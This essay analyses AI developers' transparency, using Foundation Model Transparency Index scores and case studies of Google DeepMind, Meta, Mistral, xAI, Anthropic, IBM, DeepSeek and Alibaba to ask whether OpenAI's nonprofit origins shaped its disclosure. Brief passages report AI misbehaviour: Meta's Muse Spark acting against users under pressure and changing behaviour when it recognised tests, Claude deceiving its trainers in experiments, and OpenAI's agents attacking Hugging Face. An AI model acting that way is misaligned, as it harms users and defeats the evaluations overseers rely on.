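The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is the best-known common measure for comparing OpenAI with developers that were never nonprofits. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities use it to score how much developers publish about their main general-purpose, or "foundation", model. The FMTI can show whether developers that had always been for-profit moved in the same direction as OpenAI, but it cannot measure the effect of a conversion, because OpenAI had the same capped-profit structure in all three editions.

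### How the researchers score developers

The FMTI has 100 indicators, each worth one point, for whether a developer has disclosed a particular fact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, human labour and computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover how people use the model and what rules the developer sets for them. Technical disclosure therefore counts mostly in the upstream domain, and safety disclosure in the other two.

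For the first edition of the index, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had published, scored it, and gave the companies two weeks to object. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked 19 developers to write their own reports, and 14 did. Developers could include facts they had never published, which became public when the reports were released.

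In 2025 the researchers approached 23 companies, and only seven wrote reports. The researchers wrote reports on six others, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could challenge their scores, and this stage raised scores by almost ten points on average.

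A developer can earn a point without disclosing the relevant information. Since 2025, it can do so by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. The researchers also generally award the point when a developer explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

### Why the average rose and then fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. These figures exaggerate how much companies changed. In 2024 developers revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and Bommasani and colleagues estimate that this added 14.2 points to the average score. About two-thirds of that year's rise may therefore have come from developers answering the researchers' questions.

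The fall in 2025 also has several causes. The researchers replaced 55 indicators, revised 36 and left only nine unchanged. Many indicators became stricter. For example, a developer could no longer earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation".

The researchers also scored a different set of companies in 2025. The average for the whole index fell 17 points, but the average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only about six, from 55.3 in 2024 to 49.2 in 2025. Most of the overall decline came from newcomers replacing more open developers. The five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63, while the four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

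The 2025 scores form three groups. IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. OpenAI scored 35, and the other companies in its group had never been nonprofits.

Other differences in corporate form do not predict the scores well either. Anthropic and xAI both began as public benefit corporations but scored 46 and 14. The five companies that were listed or had a listed parent averaged 46.4 and the other eight averaged 37.1, but without IBM the first group's average drops to 34.3.

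### OpenAI's fall compared with other companies'

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
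| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |

OpenAI's transparency score fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025. None of the other eight companies had ever been a nonprofit, yet six of them lost points too. Those six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and AI21 Labs) lost 14.7 points on average, so OpenAI's loss was about average for companies whose scores fell. Mistral's large loss raises that figure, however, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta lost only 10.5 on average.

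This comparison makes OpenAI's fall look smaller relative to other companies', because it leaves out IBM and Writer, the two companies whose scores rose. With them included, the other eight companies lost only 5.1 points on average. A few very large changes strongly affect all these averages, so OpenAI's rank is a more reliable guide. Its fall was the third largest of the nine, so a company picked at random from the table has a one-in-three chance of having fallen at least as far. That is not unusual enough to suggest that OpenAI's nonprofit origins or later restructuring made a difference, although nine companies are too few to rule out a modest effect.

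Mistral's fall is less comparable than the others, because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its main model no longer had open weights. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report. This matters because the seven companies that wrote reports in 2025 averaged 54, while the six that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. Some of this gap probably reflects real secrecy, since the companies that wrote reports also scored higher on six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as open weights or terms of use. They averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. OpenAI wrote its own report in both years. So did AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google and Meta, and those four lost 11.5 points on average.

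OpenAI's record looks worse over two years. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025. OpenAI lost 13 points, while the other five companies gained 11 on average. Meta, which was never a nonprofit, lost 23.

A change in legal form cannot easily explain the fall in OpenAI's score, because the researchers had finished scoring before OpenAI's subsidiary became a PBC. However, OpenAI had been planning a conversion since 2024 and could have become more guarded in anticipation. In July 2026, the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest, so the researchers had not yet scored OpenAI as a PBC.

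The flagship OpenAI model that the researchers scored also changed, from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to the reasoning model o3 in 2025. In its 2024 report OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier, although nine of the 13 companies named theirs. It also described how it enforced its usage rules in much less detail for o3 than for GPT-4.

### Technical and safety disclosure in the 2025 scores

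A company's total score combines different kinds of information. The table below shows two of them separately. Technical points come from the 30 indicators on how the developer acquired its data, what the data contained, how much computing power the developer used and how it designed the model. Safety points come from the ten indicators on risks and on safeguards built into the model.

| Developer | Main customers | Open weights | Technical points (of 30) | Safety points (of 10) |
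|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Yes | 30 | 9 |
| Writer | Businesses | No | 21 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Yes | 16 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Both | No | 4 | 7 |
| Google | Both | No | 5 | 3 |
| Amazon | Businesses | No | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Both | No | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Both | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Meta | Consumers | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Both | Yes | 7 | 0 |
| Mistral | Both | No | 0 | 1 |
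| Midjourney | Consumers | No | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Both | No | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI earned one of 30 technical points but seven of ten safety points, which fits the pattern in its system cards since GPT-4. Anthropic, a company with stockholders from the start, had nearly the same profile. It matched OpenAI's score on 85 of the 100 indicators, more than any other company did. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, while OpenAI earned two that Anthropic missed, for the terms of its reward scheme for people who report flaws and for its policy on deleting users' data.

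The company under a nonprofit's control published slightly less than Anthropic. If legal form strongly affected disclosure, it should have published noticeably different things, and probably more. Legal form probably matters less than the fact that the two companies sell similar products to similar customers and compete for the same researchers. Some of their agreement is less meaningful because both missed points that almost every company missed. Midjourney and xAI agreed on 88 indicators largely because both disclosed so little.

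Competition is a plausible reason for the missing technical points. Wan and colleagues note that companies disclosed least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google wrote that exact computing figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and might also help attackers. Companies gain little credit by admitting to a commercial motive, so these explanations are easier to believe than an appeal to safety alone.

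Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company told the researchers how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has seen the test questions during training can score well without being more capable.

Safety disclosure had similar gaps. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Three showed how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits, whereas reporting its models' abilities helps it sell them.

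### Business customers and open weights

In 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. The gap was widest in the upstream domain, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to business customers' greater need for such information.

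Customer demand only partly explains the scores, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39. One company declined to take part because it considered this sort of transparency inappropriate for a developer focused on business customers.

The three top scorers may also have had less to lose from disclosure. Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million, and IBM said its own cost $10 million. Rivals spending far more on the most capable models would have learned little from either company's methods. Demanding customers and a low risk of helping rivals can both lead an ordinary for-profit company to be open for commercial reasons.

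Developers with open weights averaged 50 points, and those without averaged 35. IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 81, account for the whole difference. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged about 30. They disclosed a fair amount about their models' design, which anyone who downloads a model can partly work out, but very little about risks.

### Company priorities and shared pressures

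Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) repeats the researchers' view that a company's score depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritise transparency, and less on incentives common to the industry. Their main evidence is the wide range of scores. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM could not have done this if lawsuits and competition forced every developer to keep its data and computing power secret.

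All six companies scored in every edition gained points in 2024 and lost points in 2025, but changes in the researchers' methods could have caused both shifts even if no company had changed its attitude. Asking companies for reports made points easier to earn in 2024, and stricter indicators made them harder to earn in 2025. Without those changes, companies that were simply following their own priorities would be unlikely to rise and fall together.

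The drop in companies' willingness to take part is better evidence of a shared pressure. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the developers approached in 2024 agreed to write reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing some kinds of information. AI21 Labs, which was near the top of the index, reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model.

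The largest American developers also received similar scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

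Scores can also vary widely when a pressure affects some companies more than others. A developer trying to build the most capable model has more to fear from imitators than one that sells less capable models to banks. "Priority" therefore describes the differences more than it explains them, because a company's priorities may come from its customers, its rivals, its founders or its legal form. The researchers' conclusion is compatible with any of these causes.

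### The missing nonprofits

The FMTI cannot be used to compare companies with nonprofits, because Wan and colleagues excluded nonprofit and academic developers. Their reason was that such developers' practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". That may be true, but they assumed it without making the comparison that would have tested it.

The index came closest to including a nonprofit developer in 2024. The highest score that year, 85, went to a joint entry by two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, and BigCode, an open scientific collaboration they supported. The entry earned every available upstream point. IBM did the same a year later under stricter rules, so a company can disclose as much about data and computing power as a scientific collaboration.

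The *Openness Index* from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, includes nonprofit and public developers. It awards each model up to 18 points for the availability of its weights and for what the developer publishes about its data and training, then converts the total to a 100-point scale. Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Ai2, and Apertus, from the public Swiss AI project, each scored 89, while OpenAI's o3 scored 6. But a Nemotron model from the chipmaker Nvidia, an ordinary listed company, scored 67.

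Because this index rates models rather than developers, it also shows differences within a single company. OpenAI's gpt-oss models earned 7 of the 18 points, according to a chart from Stanford HAI, while o3's score of 6 out of 100 corresponds to one point.

### Withheld training code and model sizes

In 2025, developers often withheld the training code of notable AI models even when they did not offer the model through an API, an online connection that lets customers use a model without downloading it. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which used a list of notable models compiled by the research group Epoch AI, developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code and only four with open-source training code. They offered 45 of the 95 through an API. Even if all 45 lacked training code, at least 35 of the other 50 lacked it too.

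In 2020, Epoch AI's list of notable models included about as many with open-source training code as with no released training code. By 2023, developers were withholding the code for most of them. Commercialisation and rising costs are a more likely explanation than legal form, since only one leading developer converted from a nonprofit. But the trend does not prove that individual companies changed their behaviour, because the mix of developers changed too. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models, and universities working alone produced one. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count.

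OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld the size, training data volume and training time of several of their most expensive models. As a result, the largest published model sizes have stayed near one trillion parameters for three years. Stanford HAI thinks these figures probably understate the real growth. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used to train many of these models, and those estimates have kept rising.

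## Developers that were for-profit from the start

Google, Meta and Anthropic were for-profit from the start, yet each stopped publishing a kind of technical detail it had once published. Since disclosure can fall this way without a conversion from nonprofit status, a conversion is not needed to explain the fall at OpenAI. The table covers these three and five other developers founded as companies.

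| Developer | Change of form | Early disclosure | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | None | Size, data volume and computing power of its largest models, until 2022 | Withholds these for its leading models and delays some papers |
| Meta | None | Detailed papers and open weights, from 2023 | Keeps its best models closed and opens smaller or older ones |
| Mistral | None | Open weights, little about data | A mix of open and proprietary models |
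| xAI | Dropped PBC status in 2024, joined SpaceX in 2026 | Weights of its first model | Weights of one older model, few technical details |
| Anthropic | None, though it listed in 2026 | Sizes of its research models, until 2022 | No sizes for Claude, a great deal about safety |
| IBM | None | Names of its training datasets | More detail about its data |
| DeepSeek | None | Open weights and technical papers, little about data | Much the same |
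| Alibaba | None | Open weights and technical papers, little about data | Much the same, with some closed models |

### Google DeepMind's limits on publishing

Until 2022 Google published the main facts about its largest language models. Its PaLM model had 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens with 6,144 of its own chips, according to a table in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023). Outsiders can estimate the computing power from the first two numbers, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token:

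6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the same figure, about eight times the computing power used to train GPT-3. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory owned by Alphabet, disclosed the same facts about its Gopher and Chinchilla models. Both laboratories described their methods and the computing power they used, but neither released the models' weights.

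Google disclosed the size and detailed architecture of PaLM in April 2022 but withheld both for its successor, PaLM 2, in May 2023. OpenAI had withheld the same information about GPT-4 two months earlier. When Google introduced its Gemini models that December, it gave sizes only for the two smallest, which run on phones.

In 2023 Google began holding back findings that might help OpenAI, after publishing several hundred AI studies since 2019, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. That April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and made the combined unit responsible for its leading models. DeepMind's researchers, who had worked mostly on long-term science, now had a product to protect from competitors.

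DeepMind also became less open about its work on proteins. In 2021 it released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. When it published AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code. By then Alphabet had a drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, that used the model. DeepMind released the code six months later, after scientists protested, but did not allow commercial use. AlphaFold 3 did not compete with ChatGPT, so rivalry between chatbots cannot be the only reason DeepMind became more guarded.

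By 2025, DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to a Financial Times report based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists and cited in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine Google now releasing the work on transformers that made ChatGPT possible.

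A six-month wait makes commercial sense if a method loses most of its competitive value in that time, which is consistent with Verrecchia's model of disclosure. But DeepMind also blocked some papers outright, including ones with sensitive details of Gemini and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The comparisons would have taught rivals little about how to build a model. Blocking them protects Google's sales and reputation, and resembles attempts by some industry sponsors in medicine to delay unwelcome results.

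According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that under its process researchers learned early what they could publish, which saved them effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. That total does not show whether DeepMind held back its most valuable papers. That same spring, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, which British lawmakers called a breach of trust, according to Fortune (2025).

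DeepMind once tried to change its legal form. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion so that it could leave Google, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on a book by Sebastian Mallaby. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, and that the talks had failed that spring. DeepMind still published its detailed papers on Gopher and Chinchilla after that. It later went from publishing freely to holding papers back without a change in its owner or legal form.

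### Meta's move away from open weights and partly back

Meta disclosed more about its first Llama model than OpenAI had about GPT-3. The paper *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gave the number of layers, the learning rate and the batch size for models of four sizes, and reported that the largest, with 65 billion parameters, took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips. It listed every source of training data with its share, from the web archive Common Crawl (67%) to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2%). It also criticised other developers for using data that was unavailable or undocumented, such as a collection described only as "Books – 2TB". Meta offered the weights to researchers.

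Touvron and colleagues named Books3 as one of their sources, and it turned out to contain nearly 200,000 pirated books. In July 2023 a group of authors sued Meta and used the paper as evidence. Later that month Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of the Llama 2 paper before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can hardly explain the change, but Meta's lawyers may well have anticipated the risk.

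Meta kept publishing its methods but gave less detail about its training data, as one would expect from a developer that fears lawsuits more than rivals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters, down to when it doubled the batch size. The paper says Meta increased the share of non-English text and mathematics and added more recent web pages, but it describes the data only by type. For Llama 4, in 2025, Meta told the researchers behind the FMTI that it had used public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public posts on Instagram and Facebook, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

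Open weights suited Meta's advertising business and, as Time noted, put financial pressure on its competitors. In 2024 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". In July 2025 he warned of the risks of superintelligence and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025).

He gave a safety reason, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Developers had disliked Llama 4 that spring, which forced a change of strategy, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Meta then hired an expensive new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to build more capable models.

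The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Meta offered API access only to selected partners, and Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. The Decoder linked the break with open weights to Meta's need to start earning back its enormous spending on AI. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) did not give the new model's size, data volume or total computing power. Meta reported only that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI had published similar relative figures for GPT-4.

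Meta's safety disclosure, by contrast, increased. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, runs to more than 150 pages and includes unfavourable results. Before Meta added safeguards, it judged that the model probably posed a "high risk" of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. On one test of whether a model will act against its users' interests under pressure, Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison never did. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta's own follow-up found that this affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. Meta has no nonprofit in its history, yet like OpenAI it published a lot about safety and very little about how it built the model.

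Meta began to release weights again within months. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. In an essay the same day, Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta also wanted to win government support and regain momentum after its models fell short of its rivals'. At the same time, Zuckerberg asked for looser rules on training data, which would benefit Meta whether or not it opened its models.

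Meta's actions in one week of October showed its policy more clearly than its statements did. On Monday the 12th, it launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, with closed weights. It would not say whether it would ever open them, though its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Meta was "still committed to open source" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). That Thursday, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, according to The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

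Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta gave away a model it had already replaced with version 1.3. The licence also protects Meta's revenue. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model, and products built on it must display "Built with Muse". Lambert adds that other prominent developers of open models set similar limits to collect a share of what hosting companies earn.

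Meta's policy in late 2026 is to sell access to its best models and give away smaller or older ones. The company has made no public commitment about when a closed model will become open. Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. This might limit his discretion, but he controls most of Meta's votes and so can replace the directors.

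### Mistral's open and proprietary models

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, became known for releasing its models' weights for free. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes how the company's Mixtral model splits its parameters into groups called experts and uses only two for each token, so only 13 billion parameters are active at a time. Mistral released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it.

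Mistral disclosed little about how it trained even its open models. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), which used Mixtral, could report only that the model's training data came "from the open Web". *Codebook LLMs* (2024) notes that Mistral did not disclose the training data, training settings or final tuning of NeMo, a later open model. People who downloaded these models could run and modify them but lacked the information to rebuild them.

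In February 2024 Mistral launched Mistral Large, its most capable model at the time, as a proprietary product and announced a partnership with Microsoft to sell it. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that commercial models would help pay for research. Mistral continued to release smaller models with open weights, but it kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in 2025, which contributed to its steep fall on the FMTI.

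Mistral later became more open again. In December 2025 it released the weights of Mistral Large 3, its largest open model until then, but did not disclose its training hardware or cost, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated). Lambert notes that Mistral had not yet released the weights of Mistral Large 4 when it announced the model in October 2026.

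Mistral has alternated between open and closed weights, and has consistently told the public little about its data. Its customers help explain why it kept some models open. European companies and public bodies that want to keep sensitive data away from American and Chinese suppliers can run an open model on their own machines, and Mistral can charge them for installing and adapting it. None of this requires Mistral to tell them how it trained the model.

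### xAI after it dropped its public-benefit commitment

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. Nevada law requires such a company to publish a yearly report on its public impact, according to The Decoder. On paper, this duty was stronger than Anthropic's in Delaware.

xAI seems to have disclosed nothing under its duty to report as a public benefit corporation (PBC). It gave up that status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports from state records. It never published an impact report, according to a Dailymotion summary of the CNBC investigation that revealed the change. xAI was a PBC for little more than a year, so it may have missed only one report. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which found the records, accused xAI of using the status for publicity.

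xAI did not announce that it had given up its status as a public benefit corporation. One of Musk's lawyers still described it as one in May 2025, in court filings against OpenAI. Because the legal commitment could lapse for a year without the lawyer noticing, it probably had little influence on what xAI's engineers published.

xAI's releases before and after the change look much alike. In March 2024, while it was still a PBC, it published the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, but not the training data. Musk had sued OpenAI about two weeks earlier, partly for keeping its models closed, and would have looked inconsistent if he had released nothing. In August 2025, more than a year after giving up PBC status, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which it had already replaced. It kept its newest models closed in both periods and disclosed little about how it had trained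 them.

xAI's safety disclosure was also thin. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a model card until the following month. Nobody can say with confidence whether xAI would have done better as a PBC, because it was too young in May 2024 to have much of a record. It also merged with Musk's social network X in 2025 and began spending far more on computing power, and either change could have affected what it disclosed.

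SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 changed xAI more than losing its public benefit corporation status had. SpaceX's investors now receive some information about xAI's finances through SpaceX's share filings. But the purchase gave xAI no new duty to explain how it trains Grok, and it left xAI's directors with no formal obligation to consider the public benefit.

### Anthropic's limited technical disclosure and its safety research

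Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, so a change in corporate form cannot explain changes in what it discloses. It came to disclose more about safety, but less about its models once it had a product to sell. In papers from 2021 and 2022, it gave the size and number of layers of research models with up to 52 billion parameters, and it released a dataset of human judgements that it had used to train them. It did not disclose Claude's size when it launched the model in March 2023, and it has not disclosed the size of any version since.

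That month, Anthropic explained in a statement of its views on AI safety that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. This is the argument about a dangerous race, and Anthropic had made some sacrifice for it. By its own account, it had an early version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, which let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT. But by 2025, Anthropic was telling the FMTI's researchers that it withheld many details to protect its competitive advantages. OpenAI's explanations had moved in the same direction, from safety alone to safety and competition.

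Anthropic makes an exception for safety research, even when it would help a competitor. In December 2022 it published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from the improved versions. The method has commercial value because it reduces the need to pay people to judge harmful answers. Anthropic has also published many studies of how to read the internal workings of its models, and experiments in which Claude deceived its trainers. Other developers can build on this work without learning Claude's size or what data it was trained on.

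This research helps Anthropic recruit and strengthens its reputation as the careful developer, which helps it sell to businesses. These benefits don't make the research less useful, but outsiders can't repeat many of the experiments because they can't inspect Claude's weights or train a copy with different data.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic made an unusual disclosure by publishing its own figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Four days earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*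 with the figures and an offer to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes.

Rivals can learn more from such figures about how well a model performs than about how to train one. Still, Anthropic released them two weeks after its shares began trading, when it might have been expected to disclose as little as possible. It had a reason to release them, because a rival had just proposed a measure that governments might one day use to limit Anthropic's models.

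### IBM and the disclosure of training data

IBM, which has been publicly traded for more than a century, discloses more about its training data than any other developer scored on the FMTI. In its 2023 paper on the first Granite models, IBM named its datasets, which included American patents, court opinions and company filings with the securities regulator. Wan and colleagues found that by 2025 IBM was disclosing six things that no other company did. IBM received full marks for data, including points for giving outsiders access to the data and for explaining it well enough for others to reproduce.

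IBM sells its Granite models to banks, insurers and governments, and promises to protect these customers against intellectual property claims. A company that makes such a promise has to know what is in its training data and has good reason to use sources it can defend. Once it has done so, publishing a list of those sources has little downside and helps it sell the models.

This works partly because IBM is not trying to build the most capable model. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a small Granite 4.0 model with 3 billion parameters that IBM trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same six-operations rule, training it took about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, a ninth of what Google used for PaLM in 2022.

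### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek, which belongs to the owners of a Chinese hedge fund, publishes a great deal about methods that leading developers want to copy. Its December 2024 paper on the V3 model disclosed that V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. The paper also explained the engineering techniques that kept the cost low. The next month, DeepSeek described how it had used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, a subject on which OpenAI had published almost nothing. DeepSeek released the weights of both models.

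DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary lead in a field that changes this fast, and that the company loses nothing by publishing and attracts talented researchers by doing so. In economists' terms, he was claiming that DeepSeek's proprietary cost is close to zero. This claim is more plausible for a developer that is catching up than for one in the lead. DeepSeek also had a wealthy parent, so it did not depend on revenue from its models.

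DeepSeek discloses almost nothing about where its data comes from. It does not release its training data or full code, so other developers have had to work out parts of the method for themselves. DeepSeek stated that its headline cost for V3, under $6 million, covered only the final training run and not earlier experiments. It disclosed much less about safety than about engineering.

Alibaba, a listed Chinese company that runs online shops and sells cloud computing, follows a similar practice. It published the sizes of its Qwen3 models and said it trained them on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* uses these numbers to estimate that training the 8-billion-parameter version took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the total for PaLM. Alibaba did not say which websites or books the tokens came from. Free models bring it customers, because many people who download Qwen need to rent computers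 to run it.

Both companies could become more secretive as they catch up, and Alibaba has shown some signs of this. In September 2025 it offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. But this did not last, at least for that line of models. In August 2026, Business Standard counted Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash among the leading open-weight models. By then, the Chinese developers had also gained an unexpected argument for openness. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself, because closed models come with restrictions on cybersecurity use.

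### What best predicts disclosure

Corporate form is a poor guide to how these developers' disclosure changed. Google and Meta became more secretive without changing form, as did Anthropic, which was a public benefit corporation (PBC) throughout. xAI lost its PBC status with no visible effect on its releases. IBM and Meta are both ordinary listed companies, but IBM names its datasets, while Meta stopped doing so in 2023.

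A developer's business model is a better guide than its legal structure to whether it will release weights. Meta gave its models away when advertising paid for them and kept the best ones closed when it began to sell access. It also made opposite choices about releasing the weights of Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open in the same week, under the same owners and executives. Google sells access to Gemini but gives away the weights of Gemma, a smaller family of models. The obvious exception is DeepSeek, which charges for access to the same models it gives away. It can do so because few customers have the machines to run a model with 671 billion parameters, and the rest will pay someone to run it.

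Market position explains some differences in disclosure that the business model does not. Between March and May 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched leading models without revealing their size, while Meta, which was behind, was publishing its methods in detail. DeepSeek and Alibaba later did the same when they were behind. A follower has less to lose from imitators and more to gain if outside developers adopt its models. But being behind does not guarantee openness. xAI disclosed little when it was well behind the leaders, and Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model when, by its own account, the model still had gaps in coding. Both companies were spending heavily in the hope of catching up and selling what they built.

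Neither explanation accounts well for what developers disclose about training data. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta have all released weights while hiding their sources, so wanting a model to spread does not make a developer open about its data. Customers matter more here. IBM's clients want to know that the data is safe to use, whereas people who download Llama or Qwen mostly want a capable, free model. Fear of copyright lawsuits gives developers a reason to keep quiet unless a buyer insists on disclosure, and Meta became vague about its sources in the same month that authors sued it.

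Eight companies are too few to separate these causes with much confidence, and two of them operate in China, where the government has encouraged open models and American export controls have restricted the supply of chips. The explanation that business model and competitive position matter most can still be tested. It predicts that Meta will open Muse Wonder once it has something better to sell, and that DeepSeek will start to withhold its methods if it takes the lead.

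## Nonprofit and public developers as a comparison

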